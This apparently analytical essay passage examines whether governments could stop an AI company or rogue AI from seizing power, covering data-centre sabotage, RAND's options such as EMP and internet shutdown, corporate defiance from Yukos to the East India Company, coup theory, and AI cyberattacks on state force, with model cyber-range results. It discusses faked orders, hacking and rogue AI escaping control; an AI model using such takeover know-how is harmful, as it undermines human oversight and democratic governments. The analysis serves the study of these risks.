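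The strikes disrupted the work done in the buildings much less than they damaged the buildings themselves. After the March damage, AWS advised its customers in Bahrain to move their workloads elsewhere, and most had done so before the April failure. An AI company could also move its weights elsewhere, but not its compute. The biggest sites take just under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and a hostile government could block the building permits and chips needed for a replacement.

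### Sabotage by rivals, and by the home state

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published a year before the Gulf strikes, argued that no country could safely race for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the project. It called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

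The argument is that sabotage is much easier than defence. A rival state could begin by spying on engineers. A single unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack might be enough for that. It could then bribe or blackmail insiders, corrupt training data or make chips fail more often. Training runs also go wrong for innocent reasons, so the victim might not notice the interference. If covert methods failed, the rival could openly hack the cooling systems or nearby power plants, and as a last resort bomb them.

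Hendrycks and his co-authors considered whether a developer could protect itself by building underground. They estimated that construction would take three to five times as long and total costs would reach several hundred billion dollars, while spies and hackers would remain a threat. They had worried about hypersonic missiles, but the Iranian strikes in the Emirates needed only drones. Reuters reported that after those strikes the Emirates began to consider underground and blast-resistant buildings for a major AI project, so at least one government thinks some protection may be worth the price.

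Their argument concerns rival countries, but most of it applies more strongly to the state where the company is based. A foreign spy agency has to hack an engineer's phone to learn what a company is training, while the home government can send inspectors and question the engineer under oath. It can order the utility to cut off the company's electricity. It doesn't have to get past another country's air defences, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to treat a police raid in Indiana as an act of war. It can also use gentler measures that a foreign attacker mostly lacks, such as occupying a building without damaging it.

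A foreign state does have some advantages. The company's local courts can't restrain that state, and most of the damage falls on others. Iran, for example, could disrupt banking in the Emirates without cutting off its own citizens.

Sabotage also works best before a model is finished. Spoiling a training run delays the next model but doesn't affect the ones the company already has. Running a single copy takes a tiny fraction of the chips needed for training, so a state that waits until a dangerous model exists has to find the places running it, which could be much smaller than New Carlisle. This matters little in late 2026 but would matter a great deal with the far stronger systems Forethought describes.

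### If local measures come too late

RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the US military, has examined what the United States could do if a dangerous AI acting outside human control had already spread around the world (Vermeer, 2025, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*). Such an AI is harder to find than a company, but a government could face some of the same difficulties if a company had scattered copies of its model across many countries.

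A state could explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, producing an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics below. Vermeer estimated that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse. Even then, the results would be highly uncertain, because metal walls without windows can weaken the pulse tenfold. The explosions might also wreck the power grid that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a nuclear war.

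Shutting down the internet wouldn't be much better. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the internet's central address directory have their headquarters in the United States, so the US government might be able to disable much of the directory. Most website name lookups would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI could keep using numerical addresses. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole internet in time. Even a partial shutdown could disrupt finance, public safety and the armed forces. His third option, releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one or compete with it for computers, was speculative and might create a new danger.

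Vermeer concluded that none of these methods was likely to be reliable. He left out local power cuts because he was looking for methods with global reach. But he noted that where authorities can identify a specific target, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than using an electromagnetic pulse. A state therefore has a good chance of physically shutting a company down while it knows where the company's compute is, and a much smaller chance otherwise.

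### Who else is using the servers

Even a local power cut can hurt the state that orders it. AP noted that AWS hosts many government departments, universities and businesses. Other large cloud companies have similar customers. Switching off a site that runs only one developer's models would do little harm except to people who rely on those models, but a shared site might also handle hospital records, bank payments and military logistics.

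A blackout is most dangerous where data centres cluster. Vermeer cites an estimate that 50% to 70% of internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, just outside Washington. If the government cut power there to shut down one AI company, it could disrupt its own communications.

A cloud provider can avoid much of this damage by closing the AI company's account and leaving everyone else's running. But its engineers have to cooperate and find every server the company uses, including any rented under other names. This works less well against Google, which trains frontier models and also rents out computers to banks and public agencies. No outside provider could separate Google's AI work from its customers' work. The government would need enough of Google's own engineers to cooperate, or it would have to shut off the customers too.

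## What happened when powerful companies defied states in the past?

States seldom have to bomb a company or even cut off its electricity. In the three recent cases that best support the sceptical argument, the authorities arrested the owner or blocked his business, and the company had no way to fight back. In two older cases, the state lost. The East India Company conquered Bengal with its own army, and an American banana trader helped overthrow the president of Honduras.

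### Yukos

In 2003 the oil company Yukos produced about a fifth of Russia's oil, and its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the richest man in the country. Yukos was merging with a rival, Sibneft, and Oil & Gas Journal's *Khodorkovsky arrest clouds Russia investment outlook* put the combined company's expected value at nearly $50 billion. Khodorkovsky openly funded two opposition parties, and several of his friends and partners sat in parliament, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Khodorkovskiy v. Russia (No. 2)* (2011).

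He might soon have had foreign protection too. ExxonMobil and ChevronTexaco were discussing buying a large stake in Yukos. *Down By Law* (Gumbel, 2003) noted that such a deal might have put the company out of President Vladimir Putin's reach.

The state first targeted people close to Khodorkovsky. Police arrested a Yukos security official in June 2003 and Khodorkovsky's business partner, Platon Lebedev, in hospital in July. Investigators then spent months searching offices and homes. Khodorkovsky visited Washington in early October, complained publicly about the raids and returned to Russia. On 25 October armed officers stormed his plane while it was refuelling in Siberia. Five days later prosecutors froze 44% of Yukos's shares, worth about $13 billion.

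Khodorkovsky had prepared for this. Gumbel reported that an American executive was ready to take over the company, and that the voting rights in Khodorkovsky's shares would pass to someone else if he couldn't use them. But these precautions couldn't protect oil fields in Siberia. In April 2004 the tax ministry demanded about €2.9 billion for the year 2000 and gave Yukos one day to pay, as the European Court of Human Rights recorded in *OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia* (2011). The ministry went to court before that day had passed.

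By December bailiffs put the debt at more than €9 billion, and the state auctioned most of Yukos's main production unit to pay it. A company that had existed for two weeks won the auction, and the state oil company Rosneft soon bought that company. Yukos became insolvent in August 2006 and ceased to exist in November 2007, four years after Khodorkovsky's arrest. He stayed in prison until the end of 2013.

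Judges and arbitrators have disagreed about whether the tax claims were a pretext. In *European Court finds Russia did not misuse legal proceedings to destroy YUKOS* (2011), the court held that Yukos had evaded taxes, but that Russia had violated its property rights by collecting the debt too quickly and inflexibly. Arbitrators in The Hague concluded in 2014 that the state had set out to bankrupt the company and remove Khodorkovsky from politics, and awarded the former majority shareholders $50 billion. The Associated Press article *Dutch Supreme Court rejects Russia's final appeal in $50B Yukos case* (2025) reported that interest had since raised the sum to more than $65 billion.

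Yukos's shareholders have collected very little of what they were awarded. OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025) listed two successes: the sale of some Russian trademarks for €1.6 million and the seizure of a plot of land in London. The legal victory came 22 years after the arrest, too late to save the company.

The Russian state won, but the fight hurt it economically and politically. An estimated $7.7 billion left the country in the four months after the first arrests, according to Gumbel, and the Moscow stock market fell 11% after Khodorkovsky's arrest. Putin's chief of staff resigned. PONARS Eurasia's *The Yukos Affair* noted that Putin still refused to bargain over the case.

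### Ant Group and Telegram

China's government subdued Ant Group without arresting its founder, Jack Ma. Ant ran Alipay, a payment app with more than a billion users, and was about to raise over $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. In a speech in Shanghai on 24 October 2020, Ma accused regulators of stifling innovation and Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops. Regulators summoned him on 2 November. The next day, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing.

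Ma then disappeared from public view for nearly three months. The authorities made Ant reorganise itself as a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. In January 2023 Ant announced that Ma would give up control, and his voting rights fell from over 50% to about 6%. Regulators fined the company about $1 billion that July. Ant then offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at roughly a quarter of what investors had expected in 2020.

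The regulators did have a financial reason to act, because Ant arranged a huge number of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk. Whatever their motive, they ended up with a profitable company that obeyed them, which may suit a government better than destroying the company, as Russia did with Yukos.

The case against Pavel Durov, who runs the messaging service Telegram, moved even faster. Dubai-based Telegram had more than 900 million users when French police arrested him on 24 August 2024, as he landed near Paris. Four days later, an investigating judge indicted him on twelve charges, including complicity in the distribution of child sexual abuse material and in drug trafficking. Investigators blamed Telegram's weak moderation and its refusal to cooperate with the police. Durov had to post €5 million bail, report to the police twice a week and stay in France.

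Within a month, Telegram announced that it would respond to valid legal requests by giving the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules. Durov played down the change. France let him travel freely again in late 2025.

### The East India Company

The East India Company, an English trading company, received its royal charter in 1600. By the 1750s it kept soldiers to guard its trading posts in India, and it fell out with Siraj ud-Daulah, the ruler of Bengal, one of the richest regions in the world. On 23 June 1757 the company's commander, Robert Clive, took about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, to fight an army of around 50,000 at Plassey. He had already made a secret deal with Mir Jafar, one of the enemy's generals, who kept his troops out of the battle. Fewer than 30 of the company's men were killed, and the company made Mir Jafar ruler of Bengal.

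When a later ruler, Mir Qasim, resisted, the company defeated him and his allies, including the Mughal emperor. In 1765, eight years after Plassey, the emperor granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. Those taxes paid for more soldiers. The company's Bengal infantry, which had already grown from one battalion in 1757 to 19 in 1764, had 74 regiments by 1857.

Britain took much longer to bring the company under control than the company had taken to conquer Bengal. The company's share price crashed in 1769, a severe famine struck Bengal in 1770, and by 1772 the company needed a government loan. Parliament lent it the money and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general and made the directors show ministers their correspondence from India. An act of 1784 put the company's political decisions under a government board. Later acts ended its trading monopolies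 and then its trade. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and in 1858 Parliament transferred its territory to the Crown.

Parliament could do this because the directors and most of the shareholders lived in Britain, and because the company's charter came up for renewal every twenty years. The company never turned its army on London. But Parliament took 85 years to end the company's rule, partly because the company had many friends there, and in that time the company conquered most of India. Sceptics can cite the outcome of 1858 as a success for the British state, but Bengal's government had lost to the company a century earlier.

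The political scientist Allison Stanger thinks technology companies, especially AI companies, are repeating this history at greater speed. In the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025), she compares the East India Company's advance through India with the rapid spread through American public life of DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led for President Trump. She warns that democracies risk "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns". The comparison fits the company's tax-collecting better than its battles, since in both cases outsiders took over functions of government with a ruler's permission. But DOGE had no army, and the president could withdraw its authority. The Mughal emperor, by contrast, approved the company's powers just after losing a war to it.

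### Sam Zemurray in Honduras

Sam Zemurray's Cuyamel Fruit Company grew bananas in Honduras and exported them. In 1910 the Honduran president, Miguel Dávila, was negotiating a deal with the United States in which American banks would lend his government money and take control of its customs revenue. The deal threatened the tax exemptions that Zemurray's business relied on.

Zemurray therefore backed Manuel Bonilla, a former Honduran president living in exile in New Orleans. He paid for a ship and weapons, and an American mercenary named Lee Christmas led the fighters. They sailed in December 1910. On 10 January 1911, the day Dávila signed the loan agreement, they captured the port of Trujillo, and soon took the larger port of La Ceiba. An American warship stopped them from advancing further, but the Honduran congress rejected the loan at the end of January. Dávila gave up the presidency in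 March after talks arranged by the Americans. Bonilla won the election that October, took office in February 1912 and rewarded Zemurray with land and tax concessions.

Removing Dávila took about three months. The American government had wanted the loan agreement, so Zemurray was defying Washington as well as Honduras, yet neither government punished him. He installed a president who would give him what he wanted rather than ruling Honduras himself. An AI company's leaders might likewise find it easier to control a president than to take office themselves.

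### What the winners had

The companies that won differed from the others in several ways at once. The East India Company appears twice in the table because it fought one state and submitted to another.

| Contest | Own armed force | Backing from a foreign state | Host state | Could the host arrest the owner? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos and Russia | No | No, only talks with foreign oil companies | Strong | Yes | Company destroyed in four years |
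| Ant Group and China | No | No | Strong | Yes | Listing stopped in ten days, Ma out of control in just over two years |
| Telegram and France | No | Little | Strong | Yes, once he landed | New policy within a month |
| East India Company and Bengal | Yes | Yes, from Britain | Rich but divided | No, the owners were in Britain | Company controlled the taxes in eight years |
| East India Company and Britain | Yes, but overseas | No | Strong | Yes | Company subordinated over 85 years |
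| Zemurray and Honduras | Yes, hired | Mixed | Weak | No, he was in the United States | President removed in three months |

An American frontier developer in late 2026 resembles Yukos on all four features. It has guards but no army, and no foreign state is known to be protecting it from Washington. The US government is far stronger than the Russian state was in 2003, and it could arrest the developer's leaders at home. A Chinese developer is in much the same position. On this evidence, the sceptic is right about AI companies today, at least in a contest with their home governments. Such a developer might do better against a small, poor country, as the East India Company and Zemurray did while their owners stayed safely abroad.

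The victorious companies had armed men, faced weaker states and had owners out of reach, so it is hard to tell which feature matters most. Durov's career helps a little. While living in Russia, he ran VK, the country's largest social network, but he lost it in 2014 after pressure from the authorities and then left the country. When Russia tried to block his other company, Telegram, in April 2018, it disrupted many unrelated online services but hardly affected Telegram, and it gave up in June 2020. Durov had no soldiers either time, but he was within the state's reach only when he lost VK. Keeping an app running despite a ban is, however, much easier than taking over a government.

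The East India Company's record also suggests that having an army isn't enough to defy a state. By the early nineteenth century the company had around 200,000 soldiers, and Parliament still stripped it of its powers through a series of acts. Its owners had families, property and reputations in Britain, and British officers would have been very hard to persuade to attack their own country.

### How far the cases generalise

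Three victories for the state would be weak evidence even if the cases had been chosen at random. If states won only 37% of such contests, there would still be about a 5% chance of three wins in a row (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). And these cases aren't random, because people remember them for their drama. They therefore leave out some easy wins for the state, such as a company giving in after a phone call from a minister, and some defeats, such as a company quietly getting the law it wants.

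This problem would remain if we added more famous cases, such as the Wagner mercenaries' march towards Moscow in 2023, the US Army's seizure of the retailer Montgomery Ward in 1944, or SpaceX's dispute with President Trump in 2025. A fair test would need to cover every serious clash between a large company and a state, including the less dramatic ones.

A bigger problem for the sceptic is that Khodorkovsky, Ma and Durov weren't trying to seize power. Khodorkovsky funded parties and hinted that he might run for president, Ma gave a speech, and Durov ignored requests from the police. All three used lawyers or kept quiet when the state moved against them. Their cases show that a strong state can punish a company that stays within or close to the law, but they are weaker evidence of what it can do to a company whose leaders are prepared to fight.

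The East India Company and Zemurray did use force to take or replace a government, but they are remembered because they succeeded. A similar plot failed in March 2004, when police in Zimbabwe arrested the British mercenary Simon Mann and dozens of his men, who were on their way to overthrow the government of oil-rich Equatorial Guinea with money from private backers. Like Zemurray, the backers had hired soldiers to attack a weak state from abroad. They failed because too many people knew about the plot and some of them talked.

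These companies depended on people, which is the main reason to doubt that any of these cases is a good guide to much stronger AI. The East India Company needed a treacherous general to win Bengal and Indian soldiers to hold it, and its rule ended after those soldiers rebelled. Zemurray needed a mercenary and a former president. A company with the far stronger AI that Forethought describes could do without such people. Arresting its owner would also achieve less if the AI could continue the plan without him. No past company had technology that could do the work of soldiers and officials, and no AI company has it in late 2026.

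A sceptic can reply that every important technology looked exceptional when it was new, and that states took control of it anyway. Britain bought out its private telegraph companies in 1870. The US government took over the railways in December 1917 and the telephone and telegraph lines in 1918, then handed them back after the First World War. In 1946 Congress barred private ownership of the materials for nuclear bombs. On this view, states will take control of AI too, and armies will be among its first big users.

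This reply is strong because it draws on many technologies over a long period, not on three famous businessmen. But it counts mainly the states that survived. Adopting a new technology doesn't save a state if a company has more of it or can pay for it longer. Several Indian rulers saw how effective the East India Company's drilled infantry and light artillery were, so they bought similar guns and hired European officers to train their men. The company still defeated Mysore in 1799 and the Marathas, its last great rivals in central India, in 1818.

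States that took over railways and telegraphs also relied on the existing workers. American trains kept running in 1918 because railway workers stayed in their jobs under government management. A government that seized a much more advanced AI company might find few employees who could run it without the models, and it would have to check those models for secret loyalties before it could trust them.

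## Would soldiers, police and officials obey orders to move against an AI company?

Siraj ud-Daulah had far more soldiers than the East India Company at Plassey, but he lost after one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, kept his troops out of the battle. A modern government could have similar trouble shutting down an AI company. It would need agents to make arrests, technicians to cut the power and perhaps soldiers to back them up. Any of these people might refuse, or wait to see who wins.

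### How officers choose a side

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, studied this choice in *Seizing Power* (2014), a book about military coups. The book draws on 300 hours of interviews and a statistical analysis of 471 coup attempts, according to his staff profile (*Naunihal Singh*, Naval War College).

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took in a coup. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers out of a pointless fight, so each officer tried to guess what the others would do and did the same. Singh found that coups don't fit well with the views of some earlier scholars, who treated them either as battles that the stronger or more skilful side wins or as votes among officers.

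To join a coup, an officer has to think both that it will succeed and that other officers expect it to succeed. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh said that plotters therefore want a public broadcast, which everyone who hears it knows that everyone else has heard too. They shouldn't use it to ask for help. According to the Kellogg Institute, he told The New York Times that the right message is "We've already won".

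Tom Davidson told Filan about another method from Singh's book. The plotters call the top commanders to a meeting and announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for support. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way if the other nine-tenths did nothing.

### A game with two units

Singh models the choice with a simple game. Suppose an AI company's leaders claim to have taken over the government, and two army units must each back one side. The first unit prefers the government and the second prefers the company, but neither wants to shoot at the other. The payoffs below are invented.

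| | Second unit backs the government | Second unit backs the company |
|---|---|---|
| First unit backs the government | First gets 3, second gets 1 | Both get −5 |
| First unit backs the company | Both get −5 | First gets 1, second gets 3 |

If both units back the same side, whether the government or the company, neither gains by switching alone. Each unit's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the first unit's estimate of the chance that the second will back the government. Backing the government is then worth 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) to the first unit, and backing the company is worth −5*p* + (1 − *p*). The government is the better choice when *p* is above 6/14, or about 43%. For the second unit, the same calculation gives a threshold of 8/14, or about 57%.

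So the unit that prefers the government will abandon it if it thinks there is a 40% chance that the other unit will support the government, and the unit that prefers the company will back the government if it thinks that chance is 60%.

Officers can act on their loyalties when a mission is safe, but on a dangerous one they have to worry about what everybody else will do. If both units got 0 from a split instead of −5, the thresholds would be 25% and 75%, and each unit would mostly follow its own preference. As a split becomes more harmful to the units, both thresholds move towards 50% and preferences hardly matter.

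The government starts with an advantage because soldiers already obey it and expect one another to continue. A company would have to overturn that expectation.

### Can the weaker side win?

Doubt about whether soldiers will obey can stop an attack on a weaker opponent, as it did in the Soviet Union in August 1991. A group of senior officials tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They had far more force than their main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, but Singh argues that Yeltsin's side convinced the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and cancelled an attack on the parliament building. An AI company without soldiers would need to create the same kind of doubt. This would be harder for an AI executive, who could not offer soldiers the respectable reason they had to side with Yeltsin, the elected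 president of Russia.

Orbach thinks Singh underrates the importance of what soldiers believe. When young Japanese officers seized central Tokyo in February 1936, some generals were sympathetic and others wavering. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down, and because the officers considered him divine, nobody important could keep supporting the rebels. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over a major television station, in line with Singh's theory, but still lost. President Erdoğan reached the public by phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

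Beth Rabinowitz raised a further problem in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Singh says that a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled the messages, but by his own account it collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested them. Seven of the eight attempts Singh examined in detail took place in Ghana, so his theory is only a rough guide to the United States.

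These objections mostly help the sceptic. Shared beliefs still work partly through what soldiers expect of each other, since a Japanese officer in 1936 knew that other officers revered the emperor too. Davidson says American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to do so too. If he is right, an AI company would find it very hard to convince them that the rest of the army had joined its side. The same attitude would make them reluctant to move against a company if the order looked illegal.

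### When soldiers refuse

Most research on military disobedience concerns rulers who order their armies to crush mass protests. *Military Dissent and Protest* (Pion-Berlin, 2022) describes soldiers torn between the president's orders and their wish to avoid killing civilians. According to Good Authority, a political science website, officers are also influenced by their material interests, offers of immunity for past abuses and, as in Singh's theory, what they expect other officers to do.

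Soldiers also have choices between full obedience and open revolt. A Harvard Belfer Center analysis of Middle Eastern armies distinguishes soldiers who stay loyal, join the opposition or leave. It found that top commanders are very likely to obey at the start of an uprising, when the outcome is still uncertain. Neu (2021) adds that soldiers can defect by carrying out their orders badly.

An order to seize an AI company's office is much easier for a soldier to obey than an order to fire on a crowd, because nobody has to die and the people inside are mostly engineers. A raid also takes only a few dozen people, so the government can choose a unit it trusts, whereas a ruler facing a million protesters needs most of his army. The research therefore gives little reason to expect soldiers to refuse a raid.

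Soldiers and police might be less willing to obey if a crowd formed around the company's building. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Signing a letter is much easier than standing in front of armed agents, but even a few hundred employees blocking the doors would turn a simple raid into the kind of order soldiers dislike.

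### Soldiers carry out a chief executive

American soldiers removed a company's boss in 1944. Sewell Avery ran Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer with 78,000 employees and 30 million customers. He refused to obey a wartime labour board's order about a union, and in April the workers went on strike. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered his commerce secretary to take over the company's Chicago plants and offices.

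*Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) reports that officials visited Avery on 26 April. A US marshal, eight deputies and nearly four dozen soldiers joined them later, although Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had objected to using the army to run a shop. Avery still wouldn't cooperate, so the attorney general, Francis Biddle, flew to Chicago and confronted him the next morning.

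In Biddle's account, printed in American Heritage's *The Perils Of An Attorney General*, Avery said "To hell with the government" and Biddle ordered his removal. Two soldiers made a seat with their hands and carried him out to the street. Their officer carried out the order, though he kept apologising to Avery.

Newspapers across the country printed a photograph of Avery in the soldiers' arms. About 60% of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake, and a Democratic senator asked whether Biddle wanted to be "an American Himmler". The government returned the company in less than two weeks. Public sympathy for Avery pressured politicians in an election year, but there is no sign that it made the soldiers disobey.

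The seizure also achieved less than the photograph suggests. Avery went on managing most of the business by telephone. After another strike in December, the government seized Ward's operations in nine cities and this time kept them until October 1945. When the army left, Avery immediately cancelled the union terms it had enforced, according to TIME. A government that removed an AI executive from his office would also need to arrest him, because otherwise he could keep working from home with a laptop and his company's models.

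The Avery case is good evidence that troops will obey an awkward, unpopular and legally disputed order against a businessman. But Avery wasn't trying to overthrow the government, and the soldiers were in no danger, so the case doesn't show what troops would do if they thought the businessman might soon be in charge of the country.

### Most of an army stands aside

Most regular Russian units did nothing to stop the mercenary company Wagner when it mutinied in June 2023, even after President Vladimir Putin called the mutiny treason on television. Wagner, owned by Yevgeny Prigozhin, had fought for Russia in Ukraine, and the defence ministry was trying to take control of its men. On 24 June they occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without a fight, and a few thousand of them drove towards Moscow. Aircraft attacked the column, and Wagner shot several down, killing at least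 a dozen airmen.

Prigozhin stopped that evening, a few hundred kilometres from Moscow, after the Belarusian president brokered a deal. Putin's government dropped the charges and let him go to Belarus. Two months later he died when his plane exploded.

Observers have explained the army's inaction in several ways. Komin (2023), in *Who Was Prigozhin Counting On to Back His Failed Mutiny?*, emphasises officers' careers. Many senior officers had risen under an earlier defence minister and had no reason to be grateful to Sergei Shoigu, the minister Prigozhin wanted to remove. Komin compares their response to workers deliberately slowing down.

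The journalists Irina Borogan and Andrei Soldatov, writing for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, think the generals were afraid of misjudging Putin. Prigozhin was an old associate of his, and the two men might make a deal, as they later did. If the generals had attacked Wagner before then, Putin might have blamed them for the bloodshed.

Unnamed Ukrainian and European officials told the Washington Post that Putin gave no orders for most of the day, although his security services had warned him at least two or three days earlier (The Moscow Times, 2023). The Kremlin called this nonsense. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary of the Post's report, many local officials decided not to try to stop the march because they couldn't believe it was happening without some agreement with the Kremlin (Court, 2023).

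These explanations are compatible, and all fit Singh's theory reasonably well. The theory also helps explain why Prigozhin failed. No army or security unit joined him as a whole, and senior officers and governors publicly declared their loyalty to Putin, as The Loop's *The downfall of Prigozhin* points out. Once it was clear other units weren't joining, an officer who sympathised with Prigozhin had good reason to keep quiet.

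Russia had several armed services partly to prevent coups. Modern Diplomacy's *How Putin's Coup-Proofing Measures Have Undermined Russia's War Effort in Ukraine* (2023) explains that rival forces with separate commanders distrust one another and find it hard to plot together. But each force can also leave dangerous work to the others. During Wagner's march, Russia's National Guard moved around the Rostov region but deliberately avoided Wagner's troops.

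An AI company in late 2026 has nothing like Wagner's tanks and anti-aircraft missiles, so agents sent to its offices would have much less to fear. The uncertainty about Putin's wishes is more relevant to an AI company. An officer ordered to arrest a chief executive would hesitate if that executive had been advising the president a week earlier. A clear public order from the president, naming the agency responsible, would remove much of that doubt.

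### Who would get the order in the United States?

American law makes it unlikely that soldiers would be the first sent against an AI company. Under the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, using the armed forces to enforce the law is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The act doesn't cover National Guard troops under a state governor's command.

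The Insurrection Act is the main exception. It lets the president send troops when a state government asks for help against an insurrection, as California did during the Los Angeles riots of 1992. He doesn't need a request when resistance keeps the courts from enforcing federal law. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower sent paratroopers to Little Rock, Arkansas, after the governor had kept nine black students out of a school. The soldiers obeyed, although many white residents were furious.

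If an AI company only ignored a court order, that probably wouldn't justify sending troops, because federal agents could still enter its buildings. If armed guards drove the agents away, the president would have a much stronger case for sending them. Franklin Roosevelt relied on a wartime law that expressly allowed him to seize plants, but Congress let it expire after the war.

FBI agents and US marshals would normally be sent first, because the Posse Comitatus Act doesn't restrict them and they search buildings and arrest people as part of their ordinary work.

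Civilian officials can refuse orders too, but refusal may not stop the government for long. On 20 October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line dismissed Cox that evening. An order that needs one signature fails only if everyone who could sign it refuses. Still, public anger over Cox's dismissal helped drive Nixon from office the following August.

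### What could weaken obedience?

A legal dispute would probably lead people to delay more often than to refuse. Military law presumes that an order is lawful, and a soldier who disobeys risks a court martial if he is wrong. That presumption doesn't cover an order to commit an obvious crime, but an order to occupy an office rarely looks criminal. Truman's officials ran the steel mills until the Supreme Court told them to stop. Still, a commander who could go to prison under the Posse Comitatus Act will want a lawyer's advice before he sends troops.

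Conflicting orders would make it harder for officers to decide whom to obey. US marshals work for the attorney general, but they are also legally required to carry out federal court orders. If a judge blocked a raid and the president ordered it anyway, some marshals would have to disobey one of them. A company planning a power grab would have a strong reason to seek such a ruling.

Officials would be more likely to hesitate under an unpopular president. The officers Singh interviewed told him that they paid little attention to politics, but they cared a lot about who would be in charge the next day. If Congress were about to remove the president, an official might reasonably delay a raid on the company to see what the next president wanted. The delay could help the company even if the official had no sympathy for it.

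Money and career prospects could also make people hesitate to obey. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including OpenAI's chief product officer at the time. An officer may own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one. Federal law bars officers and civilian officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, so the government could assign a raid to someone else. It would have more trouble identifying an officer who hoped for a job offer and hadn't told anyone.

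Faked messages are the threat that best fits Singh's theory. A company could circulate a false video of the president cancelling the raid, or of generals declaring support for the company. The video wouldn't have to fool everyone, because the raid might stall if enough officers decided to wait for confirmation.

Earlier fakes are only mildly worrying. In March 2022 hackers posted a fake video on a news channel's website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their arms. It was crude, he quickly denied it, and no surrender is known to have followed. Better fakes are easy to make in late 2026, but agents can still phone their superiors, and military orders travel over separate networks that a company would have to break into. Erdoğan's phone call during the 2016 coup attempt shows how hard it is to silence a leader who can reach the public in many ways. The risk would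 be greater with much stronger AI that could imitate hundreds of commanders at once and answer their colleagues' questions convincingly.

For now, an order to raid an AI company would meet most of the conditions under which people obey. Federal agents would have a warrant under a familiar statute, they would be doing work they do every week, and they could expect to go home afterwards. Almost none of them would need to believe that the company was about to seize power, as long as they expected their colleagues to come to work as usual.

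Physical danger could change that. No AI company is known to have armed drones guarding its data centres as of late 2026, but if one did, the first team to enter would want to know whether a second team was really coming. The government might then prefer to send machines, since fear of being abandoned wouldn't stop them, but it would have to be sure who controlled them.

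## Could AI-enabled cyberattacks keep a state from using force?

Any force a government sends against an AI company depends on computers. Government agents get their orders by email and phone, utilities control substations remotely, and aircraft need software to fly. Even without weapons, a company with a very capable model might hack those computers and stop the force before it arrived.

### What would the company have to stop?

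A police raid is the hardest response to stop with a cyberattack because it needs the least technology. Agents need a warrant, vehicles and an address. The company would have to keep the order from reaching anyone who could carry it out, for as long as the government kept trying to deliver it. It could crash the FBI's email and the local police's dispatch system, but officials could still drive to a field office and give the order in person, and a judge could sign a warrant on paper. If the company locked the data centre's electronic doors, the agents could cut them open.

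Hacking would be more useful for learning about the raid in advance than for stopping it. If executives could read the agents' messages the night before, they might have time to leave the country or send a copy of the model weights elsewhere, but the agents would still take the building and its chips.

To stop a utility from disconnecting a data centre, hackers would have to block the command from the control room to the substation, and the utility could still send a crew to open the switches by hand. Hacking is also poorly suited to keeping the power on. In the best-known attacks on power grids, hackers switched the electricity off, which only has to work once. The company would need to keep its electricity on day after day while the grid's operators tried to cut it.

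A military strike gives hackers more targets than other uses of force, because modern weapons rely on software for planning, navigation and communication. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that Pentagon testers had found serious flaws in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and took full control within a day. But to prevent a strike, the company would have to disable every weapon that could reach its buildings, including old ones with little software. A data centre can't move, so soldiers could find it on a map and destroy it with explosives.

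### What the best models can do

The most detailed public tests come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates frontier models. It builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and has a model attack them without human help.

| Simulated network | Model | Runs in which the model reached the final goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
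| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a well-protected company | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
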